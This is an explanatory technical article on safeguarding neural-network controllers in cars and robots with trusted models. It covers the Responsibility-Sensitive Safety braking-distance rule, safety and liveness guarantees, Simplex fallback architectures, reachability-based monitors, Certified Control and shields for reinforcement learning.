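# Trusted models as safeguards for learned controllers in cars, robots and other life-critical machines

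## What a trusted model is and what its guarantee says

A trusted model is a description of a machine, or of its control software, that engineers have checked against a stated safety requirement and use to argue that the machine is safe. Trusted models matter most when the control software is a neural network. A network can drive a car or move a robot arm very well, but nobody can tell from its millions of numerical weights what it will do in a new situation. A trusted model is small enough for people and proof software to analyse completely, so engineers can base the safety argument on it without analysing the network's inner workings.

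### The control loop and the limits of testing

Machines of this kind run in a loop. Sensors measure the situation, a controller turns the measurements into a command, actuators such as brakes and motors carry the command out, the machine moves, and the sensors measure again. Control engineers use the word "plant" for the machine together with the surroundings that affect it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop in discrete steps:

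xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), with uₖ = π(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the state of the plant at step k (for a car, its own position and speed and those of nearby cars), uₖ is the command, and wₖ is any disturbance to the motion, such as wind or another driver. The function f is the physics and π is the controller. In a learned controller, π comes from data or from a reward. The usual example of learning from a reward is reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries out commands, mostly in a simulator, and training makes the commands that scored well more likely. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the guarantees that come with each family of methods, and they list "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of f.

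Even extensive testing can miss a controller's failures. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained a small network to follow other cars on a simulated highway, then ran it from 1,000 random starting positions with the car in front braking hard. It never crashed. They then searched the network's inputs mathematically and found 11,059 regions containing situations in which it chose an unsafe action. When they started the simulator from those situations, with the car in front again braking hard, they got 8,713 crashes. The random starts had missed the situations where the network fails, and because positions and speeds vary continuously, no number of further runs could have covered them all.

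A complete machine is even harder to judge by its scores, because errors in perception affect planning and then motion. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a strong benchmark result for one network does not establish that the whole system stays within its limits, or that it fails safely when conditions change.

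### Two senses of "trusted model"

Engineers use the term for two different objects. One is a model of the plant. The plant model of Prebet and colleagues, for cars in a single lane, contains little more than school physics: speed is the rate of change of position, acceleration is the rate of change of speed, no car rolls backwards, and every car's speed and acceleration stay within fixed limits. It leaves out engines and the intentions of the driver in front, who may choose any acceleration within the limits at any moment.

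The model is deliberately loose because a prediction of what the car in front will do would often fail, whereas a description of everything it can do is wrong only if the assumed limits are wrong. A computer can use such a model to check any command from the network, however the network arrived at it, by working out whether any behaviour the model permits the other car could then make a crash unavoidable.

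The other kind of trusted model is a learned model that engineers alter until it satisfies a requirement. In SRI International's patent *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model*, for example, software repairs the model, its training data or its reward. The controller acts on the repaired model directly, rather than having its commands checked against it. A repaired model depends on whatever its training data contained, whereas a plant model of the first kind depends on a few constants that engineers can measure, such as how hard a car brakes. The repaired model may satisfy the requirement even if the car does not satisfy it on the road.

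### The braking-distance rule

The rule below, for how far a car must stay behind another, contains nearly everything that a trusted model of the plant involves. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

Two cars travel at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The follower's brakes take hold at most 0.5 seconds after the leader starts braking, and from then on they surely slow the car by 5 m/s² or more. The leader may brake at up to 8 m/s². A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b) metres, so in the worst case:

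- the leader stops after 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 m;
- the follower covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 m before its brakes take hold, and another 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 m after that.

The gap must make up the difference: 90 + 15 − 56.25 = 48.75 m, plus the length of a car if one measures from front bumper to front bumper. In general, with v₁ and b₁ for the leader's speed and hardest braking, v₂ and b₂ for the follower's speed and surest braking, and ρ for the reaction time,

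gap > v₂ρ + v₂²/(2b₂) − v₁²/(2b₁)

and the gap must of course be positive too. This version lets the follower hold its speed during the reaction time. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the full rule with its proof, and there the follower may even be speeding up when the leader brakes. An acceleration of 2 m/s² during that half-second would raise the gap to about 55 m.

Suppose that both cars can brake at 8 m/s². The two braking distances cancel, and only the 15 m of reaction distance remain. So 33.75 of the 48.75 metres, more than two thirds, come from assuming that the leader may brake much harder than the follower can count on braking itself. The follower cannot measure the leader's brakes, so someone has to choose the figure of 8 m/s², and that choice affects the spacing of traffic more than the reaction time does.

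The rule prevents later crashes as well as those in the next few seconds. A state can be unsafe even if nothing bad has happened yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no command can prevent the crash. A safe set leaves out such states and contains only those from which some available action keeps the machine inside the set, and out of harm, from then on.

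For the two cars, the safe set follows from comparing where each would come to rest. Let x₁ and x₂ be their positions, L the length of a car, and s the time left before the follower's brakes take hold. The margin between the two stopping points is

m = (x₁ + v₁²/(2b₁)) − (x₂ + v₂s + v₂²/(2b₂)) − L

If m is positive when the leader starts to brake, it never falls. The leader's stopping point stays where it is under full braking and moves further away under gentler braking. The follower's stopping point doesn't advance while the follower waits, because x₂ grows exactly as fast as v₂s shrinks, and it stays put or moves back once the follower brakes at b₂ or harder.

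The cars also cannot touch while m is positive. At the moment of contact, the follower would have to be moving at least as fast as the leader. Because the follower has weaker brakes, its stopping point would be level with the leader's or beyond it, so m would be zero or less.

The learned controller can now drive. At least every half-second, the car recomputes m with s reset to 0.5. If m is positive, the controller may hold the car's speed until the next check (a command to accelerate needs a larger allowance). Otherwise, the car brakes. In both cases the car will be in the safe set at the next check and at every later one, however long the trip lasts.

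The pattern is old in computer science. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, proved that a program never does something wrong by showing that it starts in a legitimate state and that every step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. Prebet and colleagues used this type of argument in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving machines, and let reaction time and braking force vary within their bounds. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a formal proof of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety version.

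The argument requires the follower's assumed braking to be weaker than the leader's, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens when it is stronger. If the leader brakes at 5 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s², both from 30 m/s, the formula gives a negative minimum gap, so any positive gap seems safe. But the follower keeps its full speed for half a second while the leader is already slowing, and it closes about 1.7 m before the speeds match. If the initial gap is smaller than that, the cars collide while braking, even though the follower's calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the rule to cover this case. Hasuo's theorem remains correct because he lists the ordering of the two braking rates among its assumptions and calls it crucial, but using the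 formula without checking that assumption can give an unsafe gap.

### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a conditional statement. If certain assumptions hold and the machine starts in its safe set within a certain operating domain, then a property holds with some degree of certainty for some length of time. Two guarantees that both use the words "provably safe" can differ in all of these parts.

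Lamport divided properties into safety, meaning that something will not happen (the follower never touches the leader), and liveness, meaning that something must happen (the car eventually reaches its exit). *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the division exact. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

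A monitor can detect a safety violation because the violation occurs at a specific moment. It can never detect that a car has failed to eventually reach its exit, because the car might still get there later. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property. If the car must reach the exit within ten minutes, a monitor can check at ten minutes whether it has.

A system can also satisfy every safety property by doing nothing, as a post in the newsletter Computer Things points out. For example, a car that never leaves the garage will never hit the car in front. Koopman and colleagues use "permissiveness" for how freely a system can operate without violating its safety constraints. A safety guarantee doesn't measure permissiveness, so anyone comparing two safe controllers should ask about it separately.

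Certainty is the next part. The braking rule is a worst-case guarantee: it covers every behaviour of the leader within the stated limits, with no probabilities involved. Other guarantees hold only with a stated probability. Schoellig and colleagues describe a still weaker form, common in reinforcement learning, which bounds the expected total of some cost of violations:

E[Σ c(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ d

A controller can satisfy this and still crash occasionally. If a crash counts as 1 and the budget d is 0.01 per trip, one trip in a hundred may end in a crash.

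A probability also means little without a time horizon. Suppose each check of a controller has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the checks fail independently, and there are ten per second. The chance of at least one failure in an hour's drive is then about 3.5%. A worst-case proof can have a short horizon too. A proof for the next five seconds does not cover the sixth, unless those five seconds end in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as stopped off the road. The braking rule has no such limit because of the safe set.

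The guarantee also depends on the operating domain, the set of conditions under which it is meant to hold. Braking rates of 5 and 8 m/s² are plausible for dry, level tarmac. On ice, if the follower could count on only 1 m/s² while the leader, on a patch of clear road, might still brake at 8, the rule would require a gap of nearly 409 m. Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want to use a car that always kept the distance suited to an icy hill. A narrow domain makes the rule usable but doesn't settle how the car would detect that it has left the domain.

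The assumptions come last and cause most of the difficulty. The braking rule needs correct measurements of the gap and both speeds, a reaction within half a second, brakes that deliver at least 5 m/s², and a leader that brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If one of these fails, the proof no longer applies at all, as Hobbs and colleagues warn for any system that departs significantly from its model. For example, a follower at the edge of the permitted gap whose worn brakes manage only 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5 will, in the worst case, hit the stationary leader at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h.

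Some assumptions about other people are unavoidable. In Hasuo's example, a car with other vehicles on every side can do nothing if they all close in. Hasuo also excludes the case where a comet brings the car ahead to an instant halt, which is uncontroversial. But many events are likelier than a comet strike and rarer than a car ahead with unusually good brakes, and someone must decide which of them the guarantee will cover. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to record such decisions as contracts between components, which state the sensor quality, delays and operating conditions under which each component's output should be reliable.

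### Verified, validated and certified

In the definitions given by Hobbs and colleagues, verification determines whether a system meets its requirements ("Did we build the system right?"), while validation determines whether it meets its users' needs ("Did we build the right system?"). Validating a model means evaluating how well it represents reality. Certification determines whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its class.

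For the braking rule, verification means proving that m stays positive. Validation means checking the model by measuring how hard real cars brake, on wet roads and with old tyres. Certification means that an authority approves the finished car against a published standard. None of these implies the others, and validation is the one most often missing from papers that present a provably safe controller.

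Prebet and colleagues encountered the difference in their own study. They had built their plant model from a written specification, in which the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator as supplied, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, and a separate routine adjusted the car's speed to meet the target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" would lower the target to 15 m/s and the car would speed up. The proof, though correct for the specification, did not apply to the simulator until they changed its settings to match.

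### Three ways to use a trusted model

A rule such as m > 0 does nothing until engineers connect it to the learned controller, and there are three routes.

Engineers can wrap the controller in a monitor that checks each command against the rule. When a command fails, the wrapper brakes or substitutes a safer command. The proof covers the monitor, the brakes and the plant model, but not the network. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the proof therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers need not repeat it after retraining.

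Engineers can replace the learned controller with one simple enough to check as a whole, either a repaired model or a short program that people can read. No separate safeguard then has to overrule it on the road, but the simpler controller must also drive well enough to be useful.

They can instead keep the network and verify it by proving, before deployment, that its own command satisfies the rule in every state of the safe set. If the proof succeeds, the car needs no monitor for that property. Verification can require a lot of computation. For a network with just two layers of 16 neurons, the search by Prebet and colleagues took 1.9 hours, and the effort grows exponentially with the size of the network.

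## Switching to a trusted controller when the learned one nears danger

The oldest way to safeguard a learned controller is to keep a simpler one ready and switch to it while it can still keep the machine safe. This design, called the Simplex architecture, has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a trusted fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

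### From factory upgrades to neural networks

Lui Sha's group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute originally developed Simplex so that factories and armed forces could change control software without shutting anything down, rather than for use with neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant whose researchers had found a better process. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) also aimed to make software changes possible without a shutdown in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*.

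The usual protection against computer failure was to run several computers and follow the majority, which doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old ones outvote them. If they upgrade the majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues instead let two controllers give different commands, as long as both meet the same safety requirements. They demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bug they liked, but control of the pole never got worse than before.

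Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* use a small model to show why one simple fallback may be better than three sophisticated controllers that vote. In the model, a program of complexity C built with effort E works correctly with probability e^(−C/E). With C = 1 and E = 10, one team produces a program that works 90.5% of the time. If three teams each get a third of that effort, each program works 74.1% of the time, and a majority of the three is right only 83.3% of the time, even if their failures are independent. The numbers are illustrative, but the trade-off explains why Sha prefers to put effort into a core simple enough to get right. The slides already list neural networks among the hard-to-verify methods that could go on the high-performance side.

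*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives an example from sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they can. They can guarantee a correctly sorted list by letting the fast program rearrange the list, checking that the result is in order, and running the slow program if the check fails or the fast program takes too long.

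A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody has a definition of the correct command to compare it with. Sha proposes checking the command's consequences instead. The monitor rejects any command that might put the machine in a state the fallback could not recover from, and accepts all others, even poor ones.

### One control cycle

Let R be the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the machine back without harm. The machine starts in R, and each cycle then goes as follows:

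1. The sensors report the state xₖ.
2. The learned controller proposes a command uₖ.
3. The monitor uses the plant model to work out every state the machine could be in at the next check if it carried out uₖ, given the permitted disturbances.
4. If all of those states lie in R, the command goes to the motors. If any lies outside, the fallback issues a command instead.

In symbols, uₖ passes only if f(xₖ, uₖ, w) ∈ R for every permitted disturbance w.

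The safety argument is the one Lamport used for programs. The monitor lets a command through only if it will leave the machine in R at the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over from xₖ, which is still in R. So the fallback can rescue the machine at every check, however badly the learned controller behaves. The monitor must also make sure that nothing harmful happens between checks. In the braking-distance rule, for example, the fallback is braking, R is the set of states where the margin m is positive, and resetting s to half a second provides the look-ahead.

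The look-ahead in step 3 is easy to leave out, since it seems enough to check whether the machine is in R now. A stripped-down balancing machine shows why it isn't. Let its tilt x obey

dx/dt = x + u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

where u is the motor's push and time is in seconds. The tilt grows by itself, and faster the larger it gets. At a tilt of 1 the motor's full push only just holds the machine, and beyond 1 nothing can save it.

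Suppose the monitor checks only the current tilt, once every 50 milliseconds. At x = 0.95 the machine can still recover, so the learned controller stays in charge. If that controller then pushes the wrong way with full force, the tilt at the next check is 1.95e^0.05 − 1, or about 1.05, and the machine will fall. A monitor that predicts the tilt one cycle ahead blocks that push at any tilt above 2e^−0.05 − 1, or about 0.90. At 0.95 it would still allow a strong enough push in the right direction.

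### Finding the recovery region

Like the car speeding towards a nearby wall, a machine can be impossible to save while it is still within all its limits, such as a maximum angle or engine speed. The monitor therefore needs a smaller region inside those limits, and the classical tool for finding it is a Lyapunov function.

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. V falls whenever the fallback is in control, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If V is below some value c when the fallback takes over, the machine can't leave the region where V < c while the fallback is in control. Engineers make c as large as they can while keeping the whole region within the machine's limits.

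For the balancing machine, let the fallback push against the tilt with u = −2x until the motor reaches its limit, and let V = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x(x + u)

Up to a tilt of 0.5, this rate equals −2x², which is negative. Between 0.5 and 1, the motor gives its full push and the rate becomes 2x(x − 1), also negative. By symmetry, the same holds for tilts to the other side. So R is the region where V < 1, and in this example it contains every state that any controller could save.

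Most machines have several state variables, and the monitor must evaluate them together. A pole that leans a little but is swinging back may be safer than one that is nearly upright and falling fast. The usual choice of V is xᵀPx, where x now lists all the variables and the matrix P sets the weight of each variable and each pair of variables. The region V < c is then an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse, and standard software finds the largest one that fits inside the limits.

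The region of attraction is the full set of states from which the fallback eventually brings the machine to its target. The ellipsoid usually covers only part of this region, so the monitor takes over too early, which is the most common complaint about Simplex. Suppose an engineer had analysed the balancing machine's fallback only up to the tilt where the motor reaches its limit. The certified region would end at 0.5, and the monitor would refuse a full push the wrong way from about 0.43 on. This would be safe, but the learned controller would lose more than half of its range. With four state variables, halving the range of each leaves a sixteenth of the volume.

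Sha expected this to matter little. According to Foo's slides, a fallback built for stability generally has a larger safe envelope than the high-performance controller, so it should seldom get in the way. That may well be true of the fallback's real region of attraction, but the monitor can use only the certified part, which can be much smaller for a nonlinear machine. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) also faults existing ways of designing fallbacks for not trying to make the region as large as possible and for setting no deadline for recovery. Its method aims to do both.

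Another approach is to ask for less than a Lyapunov function. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, functions that only have to prove that the machine never crosses from the recoverable region into danger under the fallback. Write h for such a function, positive inside the region and zero at its edge. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), a Taylor expansion of the certificate gives a cheap test for each command. In its simplest form, for a cycle of length T, the test is

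h + T·(dh/dt) − ½MT² > 0

where M is the largest possible size of h's second derivative during the cycle. If the left side is positive, h stays positive until the next check and at every moment before it. For the balancing machine at x = 0.95, with h = 1 − x² and a full push the wrong way, the first two terms are 0.0975 and −0.185. The monitor refuses the push without even needing the third.

However R is computed, it applies to the machine as the engineers modelled it. A broken part can change how the machine moves, and Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may then no longer work.

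### Handing control back

After the fallback takes over, the monitor has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. If it does so as soon as the machine is just inside R, a faulty learned controller will push the machine back to the edge, and the two controllers may alternate many times a second. The machine stays in R throughout, so the safety argument still holds, but the switching wears out motors and may keep the machine from doing anything useful. The standard remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the fallback takes over near the edge of R and gives control back only once the machine is well inside.

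A variant called Neural Simplex adds rules for returning control to the neural network and a module that retrains the network while the machine is in use. Retraining is meant to reduce how often the monitor has to reject the network's actions. The safety proof still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the network. The barrier-certificate work combined Neural Simplex with its own switching test, which takes little compute, on a microgrid, a small local power network. There, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the voltage.

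### Isolating the trusted software

The argument so far assumes that the monitor and the fallback run correctly and on time. Sha says engineers must verify, among other things, that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part and that the simple part always gets to run when it needs to. Engineers must also turn the proved switching rule into code without mistakes, a step that tools such as VeriPhy automate. In the 1995 design, the new software ran in its own memory and could reach the outside world only through the safety unit. The safety unit could be given priority on the processor, so that a program stuck in a loop couldn't keep it from running.

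Both controllers still depend on the same operating system and processor. *The System-Level Simplex Architecture* addresses faults in either by designing hardware and software together, and its tests on an inverted pendulum included deliberate operating-system faults.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that neural networks usually run on Linux and large software libraries, all of which are open to attack. The libraries are also built to be fast on average, so a command sometimes arrives late, which can be as dangerous as a wrong command. Nesti and colleagues therefore split a single chip into two domains. A hypervisor, a small program that sits beneath the operating systems, gives each domain its own processors, memory and devices. The network runs in one domain, and the monitor and the fallback run in the other, which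 also controls the motors and the sensors that safety depends on.

The first test used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole at its end. The learned controller was a network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor computed xᵀPx from the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole. It switched to the fallback when the value reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1. It also checked whether the network's latest command had arrived on time. When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and then returned control to the network.

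The mechanism worked in the experiment, but with less margin than one might like. The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. Nesti and colleagues also left out the one-cycle look-ahead, though they state that stability requires it. They cite the tight timing and an ellipsoid much smaller than the true region of attraction, and they never saw the pendulum jump past the edge. The part of the region outside the ellipsoid thus provided a safety margin in place of the prediction. They tested the edge of the ellipsoid in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state that the fallback failed to recover. As they acknowledge, such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

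Nesti and colleagues also tested a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long with two bends. Its wheels slid on the smooth floor, and they set the switching distances by experiment instead of deriving a region from a model. The monitor used only a laser scanner. As the rover neared an obstacle, the trusted side limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

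The rover stopped short of a wall when commanded to drive at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in its path, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, but the monitor slowed it near the walls, and it reached the end without a collision or an emergency stop.

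The side distances, however, were a compromise. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and cautious side limits would have stopped the rover repeatedly for no reason. Nesti and colleagues chose smaller ones, partly because the network could not normally command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that restriction, so the successful run is encouraging but doesn't establish that the side limits are safe at 2 m/s. The trusted part of the rover's system was also not very small. It ran a reduced version of Linux and a robotics framework, ROS 2, which sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

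### Computing the answer while the machine runs

A monitor that does some of its computation during operation needs to consider only the machine's current situation, whereas a region computed in advance has to allow for every situation the machine might meet. The monitor uses reachability analysis, in which a program starts from the current state and computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach within a certain time. If that set touches an obstacle, or a state from which the fallback could not recover, the fallback takes over.

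*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* brought this calculation into Simplex, and later work tried it on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The researchers fitted a model of the car's motion to data and trained several controllers for it, some by reinforcement learning. At each check, the monitor computed where the car could go and whether it could hit anything. They tested the system in simulation and on the actual car, but only with stationary obstacles and a track known beforehand, which leaves out much of what makes real driving hard.

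Because the computed set must contain every possible state, the program rounds it outwards at each step, and the accumulated rounding can make the set include crashes that could never happen. Making the set tighter takes more computing time. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, note that earlier online methods improved their answer for as long as they ran, whereas many safety-critical machines need a fixed upper limit on computing time. *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a targeted calculation during operation to extend a region computed in advance, so that the fallback doesn't take over needlessly. One of its case studies is a self-driving car on a race track.

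Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. At each cycle, the fallback supplies a complete backup plan, such as "brake steadily until stopped". The monitor predicts what would happen if the machine carried out the learned controller's command once and then followed the plan. If nothing harmful would happen and the machine would end in a state where it can safely stay, the monitor allows the command and stores the plan. Otherwise, the machine follows the plan stored in the previous cycle.

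If the machine starts with a checked plan, it always has one stored. The fallback can therefore be a neural network or an elaborate optimiser that nobody could verify in advance. A bad fallback reduces performance, because its plans often fail the check and the machine keeps stopping, but it can't cause a crash if the model's assumptions hold. This method requires more computation in every cycle.

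### Choosing among several fallbacks

A single fallback may also be the wrong one for the situation. A slow controller can recover from further away, while a faster one gets the machine back to work sooner. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) let the monitor choose between two fallbacks for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path along a pavement. Both steered towards a point further along the path, one at 1 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s. The team picked them from 24 candidates, each of which took about 100 minutes to verify on a laptop.

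They did most of the reachability analysis before the robot moved. Whether a fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they computed a separate recoverable region for each range of curvature. During driving, the monitor uses only the regions for bends the robot could meet during a recovery. This lets the robot operate in a larger area than if a single region had to hold for every bend.

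The monitor allows a command from the learned controller if at least one fallback controller could recover from the state that command leads to, and it stores which fallback that is. If no fallback could recover, the monitor switches to the stored one. During the recovery, it may switch to another fallback only if that one recovers faster, so the robot can't alternate between them. The monitor returns control to the learned controller when the robot is near the path.

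The method worked as intended in a simulation that used exactly the model behind the proof. Jäger and colleagues reversed the high-performance controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per set-up, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both fallbacks available, the monitor switched controllers when the robot was 0.44 metres off the path on average, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one was available, so having both gave the high-performance controller only a few centimetres more freedom.

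A look-ahead of one 50-millisecond cycle was enough there, but far too short in a more detailed simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, or on the real robot. The table gives the largest distance from a circular path, in metres, across all the set-ups Jäger and colleagues tried. The limit was 1 metre.

| Look-ahead | Detailed simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 3.28 | 11.44 |
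| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The proof assumes the robot responds instantly and never slips. On the real robot, the long look-ahead compensates for what the model leaves out. Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial and error, and they suggest including slip and motor delays in the offline analysis instead.

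A longer look-ahead also makes the monitor more restrictive, because its predictions are based on the same command continuing for the whole period. For the balancing machine, 0.75 seconds of full push would end in a fall even from upright, so a monitor with that look-ahead would block every full push in the direction of the tilt, however brief.

Having a choice of fallbacks did some harm on the real robot, although it was meant to help. With a ten-cycle look-ahead, either fallback alone kept the robot within the limit in all 86 interventions. With both available, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, which Jäger and colleagues traced to switches straight to the faster fallback. The finite number of switches prevented oscillation, as promised, but the regions that justified each switch came from the idealised model.

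They then had a neural network trained to imitate a human driver control the robot, with a look-ahead of 12 cycles. In three runs on an outdoor course, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. Excluding false alarms at the start and end of the course, the monitor stepped in about once per run, for about a second at most. Since the network drove well, these runs mainly show that the monitor can leave a competent controller alone. The runs with reversed steering provide the evidence that it can restrain a bad one. The monitor's decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, a small part of the 50-millisecond cycle.

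### Certified Control

All of these monitors need data on the state of the machine and its surroundings. On a road, much of that data comes from perception software that is itself a large neural network. If the monitor had to recognise pedestrians by itself, it would become too large to verify. Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex also address this dependence on neural networks for perception.

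In Certified Control, an architecture for self-driving cars, the learned main controller has the difficult job of producing evidence that each command is safe. It must submit this evidence, called a certificate, with the command. A small trusted checker tests the evidence, and if the certificate is missing or inadequate, the car brakes.

If the command is to keep driving at the present speed, the certificate might consist of selected laser readings of the road ahead. The checker would test whether each beam travelled further than the car's braking distance before hitting anything, and whether the beams are too close together for a person or vehicle to fit between them. Selecting the readings may take sophisticated software, for instance to discard reflections from falling snow, but checking them takes only arithmetic. The sensor must digitally sign the readings, because otherwise a faulty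 controller could invent them.

A controller that gathers evidence poorly makes the car brake unnecessarily, so the complaint about early switching applies here too. The more serious weakness is that the evidence can pass the check when the road isn't clear. For example, a laser beam can pass through a pane of glass, and a checker that tests only distances and spacing would then accept a certificate for a road that the glass is blocking.

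## Correcting single commands: shields and safety filters

When a Simplex monitor rejects a command, a different controller takes over and usually abandons the learned controller's task. A safety filter changes only the command. Suppose the learned controller commands a robot to move at 8 m/s towards a wall and 3 m/s along it, but the robot can safely approach the wall at no more than 5 m/s. A fallback controller would brake, whereas a filter would reduce the 8 m/s to 5 m/s, leave the 3 m/s unchanged, and let the learned controller choose the next command.

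Both designs can use the same test of what is safe. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a study of robot hands, includes both among its baselines. One runs the learned controller's action until the filter predicts a violation and then switches to a fallback action, while the other searches for the acceptable action closest to the controller's.

### Shields: safety as a game

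A shield is a filter for machines that choose from a finite list of actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield by treating control as a game between the controller and its environment.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, the controller opens or closes an inlet valve. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. Within those rules, the controller should learn to use as little energy as possible.

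Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. Software turns the requirements into a finite set of states that record, for instance, how long the valve has been in its present setting. It then combines these states with a coarse model of the tank to form a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment changes the water level in any way the model allows, and then the controller sets the valve. The environment wins if any requirement is broken.

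The software finds the states from which the controller can always win by working backwards:

1. Start with all states in which no requirement is broken.
2. Remove every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the controller no action leading to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The remaining states form the winning region, which is the safe set of the game. The shield then removes every action that would lead out of it.

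For the tank, the shield enforces two limits that nobody had to work out by hand. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, and anything above 99 counts as too full in the model. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow could drain 3 litres.

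A shield can go before the controller and give it a list of permitted actions, or after it and replace any forbidden action. The second arrangement also works with an already trained network that can't accept a list. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that in both arrangements the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. But if the real environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won by the controller whatever happens next, so the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if water could flow into the tank at 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, opening the valve at 93 litres could overfill it.

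Computing the shields took two seconds or less for the tank, two small grid worlds and a simulated car driving around a block. But these problems are tiny, and the number of states multiplies with every variable added to the model.

In many real situations, no action is safe against everything the environment might do. A pedestrian might always step off the kerb, so a shield that blocked every action that could lead to harm would never let the car move. Probabilistic shields instead block actions based on their probability of harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses probabilistic model checking to calculate these probabilities from a model whose transition probabilities are known. A shield can then block any action that is much riskier than the safest one available, which always leaves at least one action.

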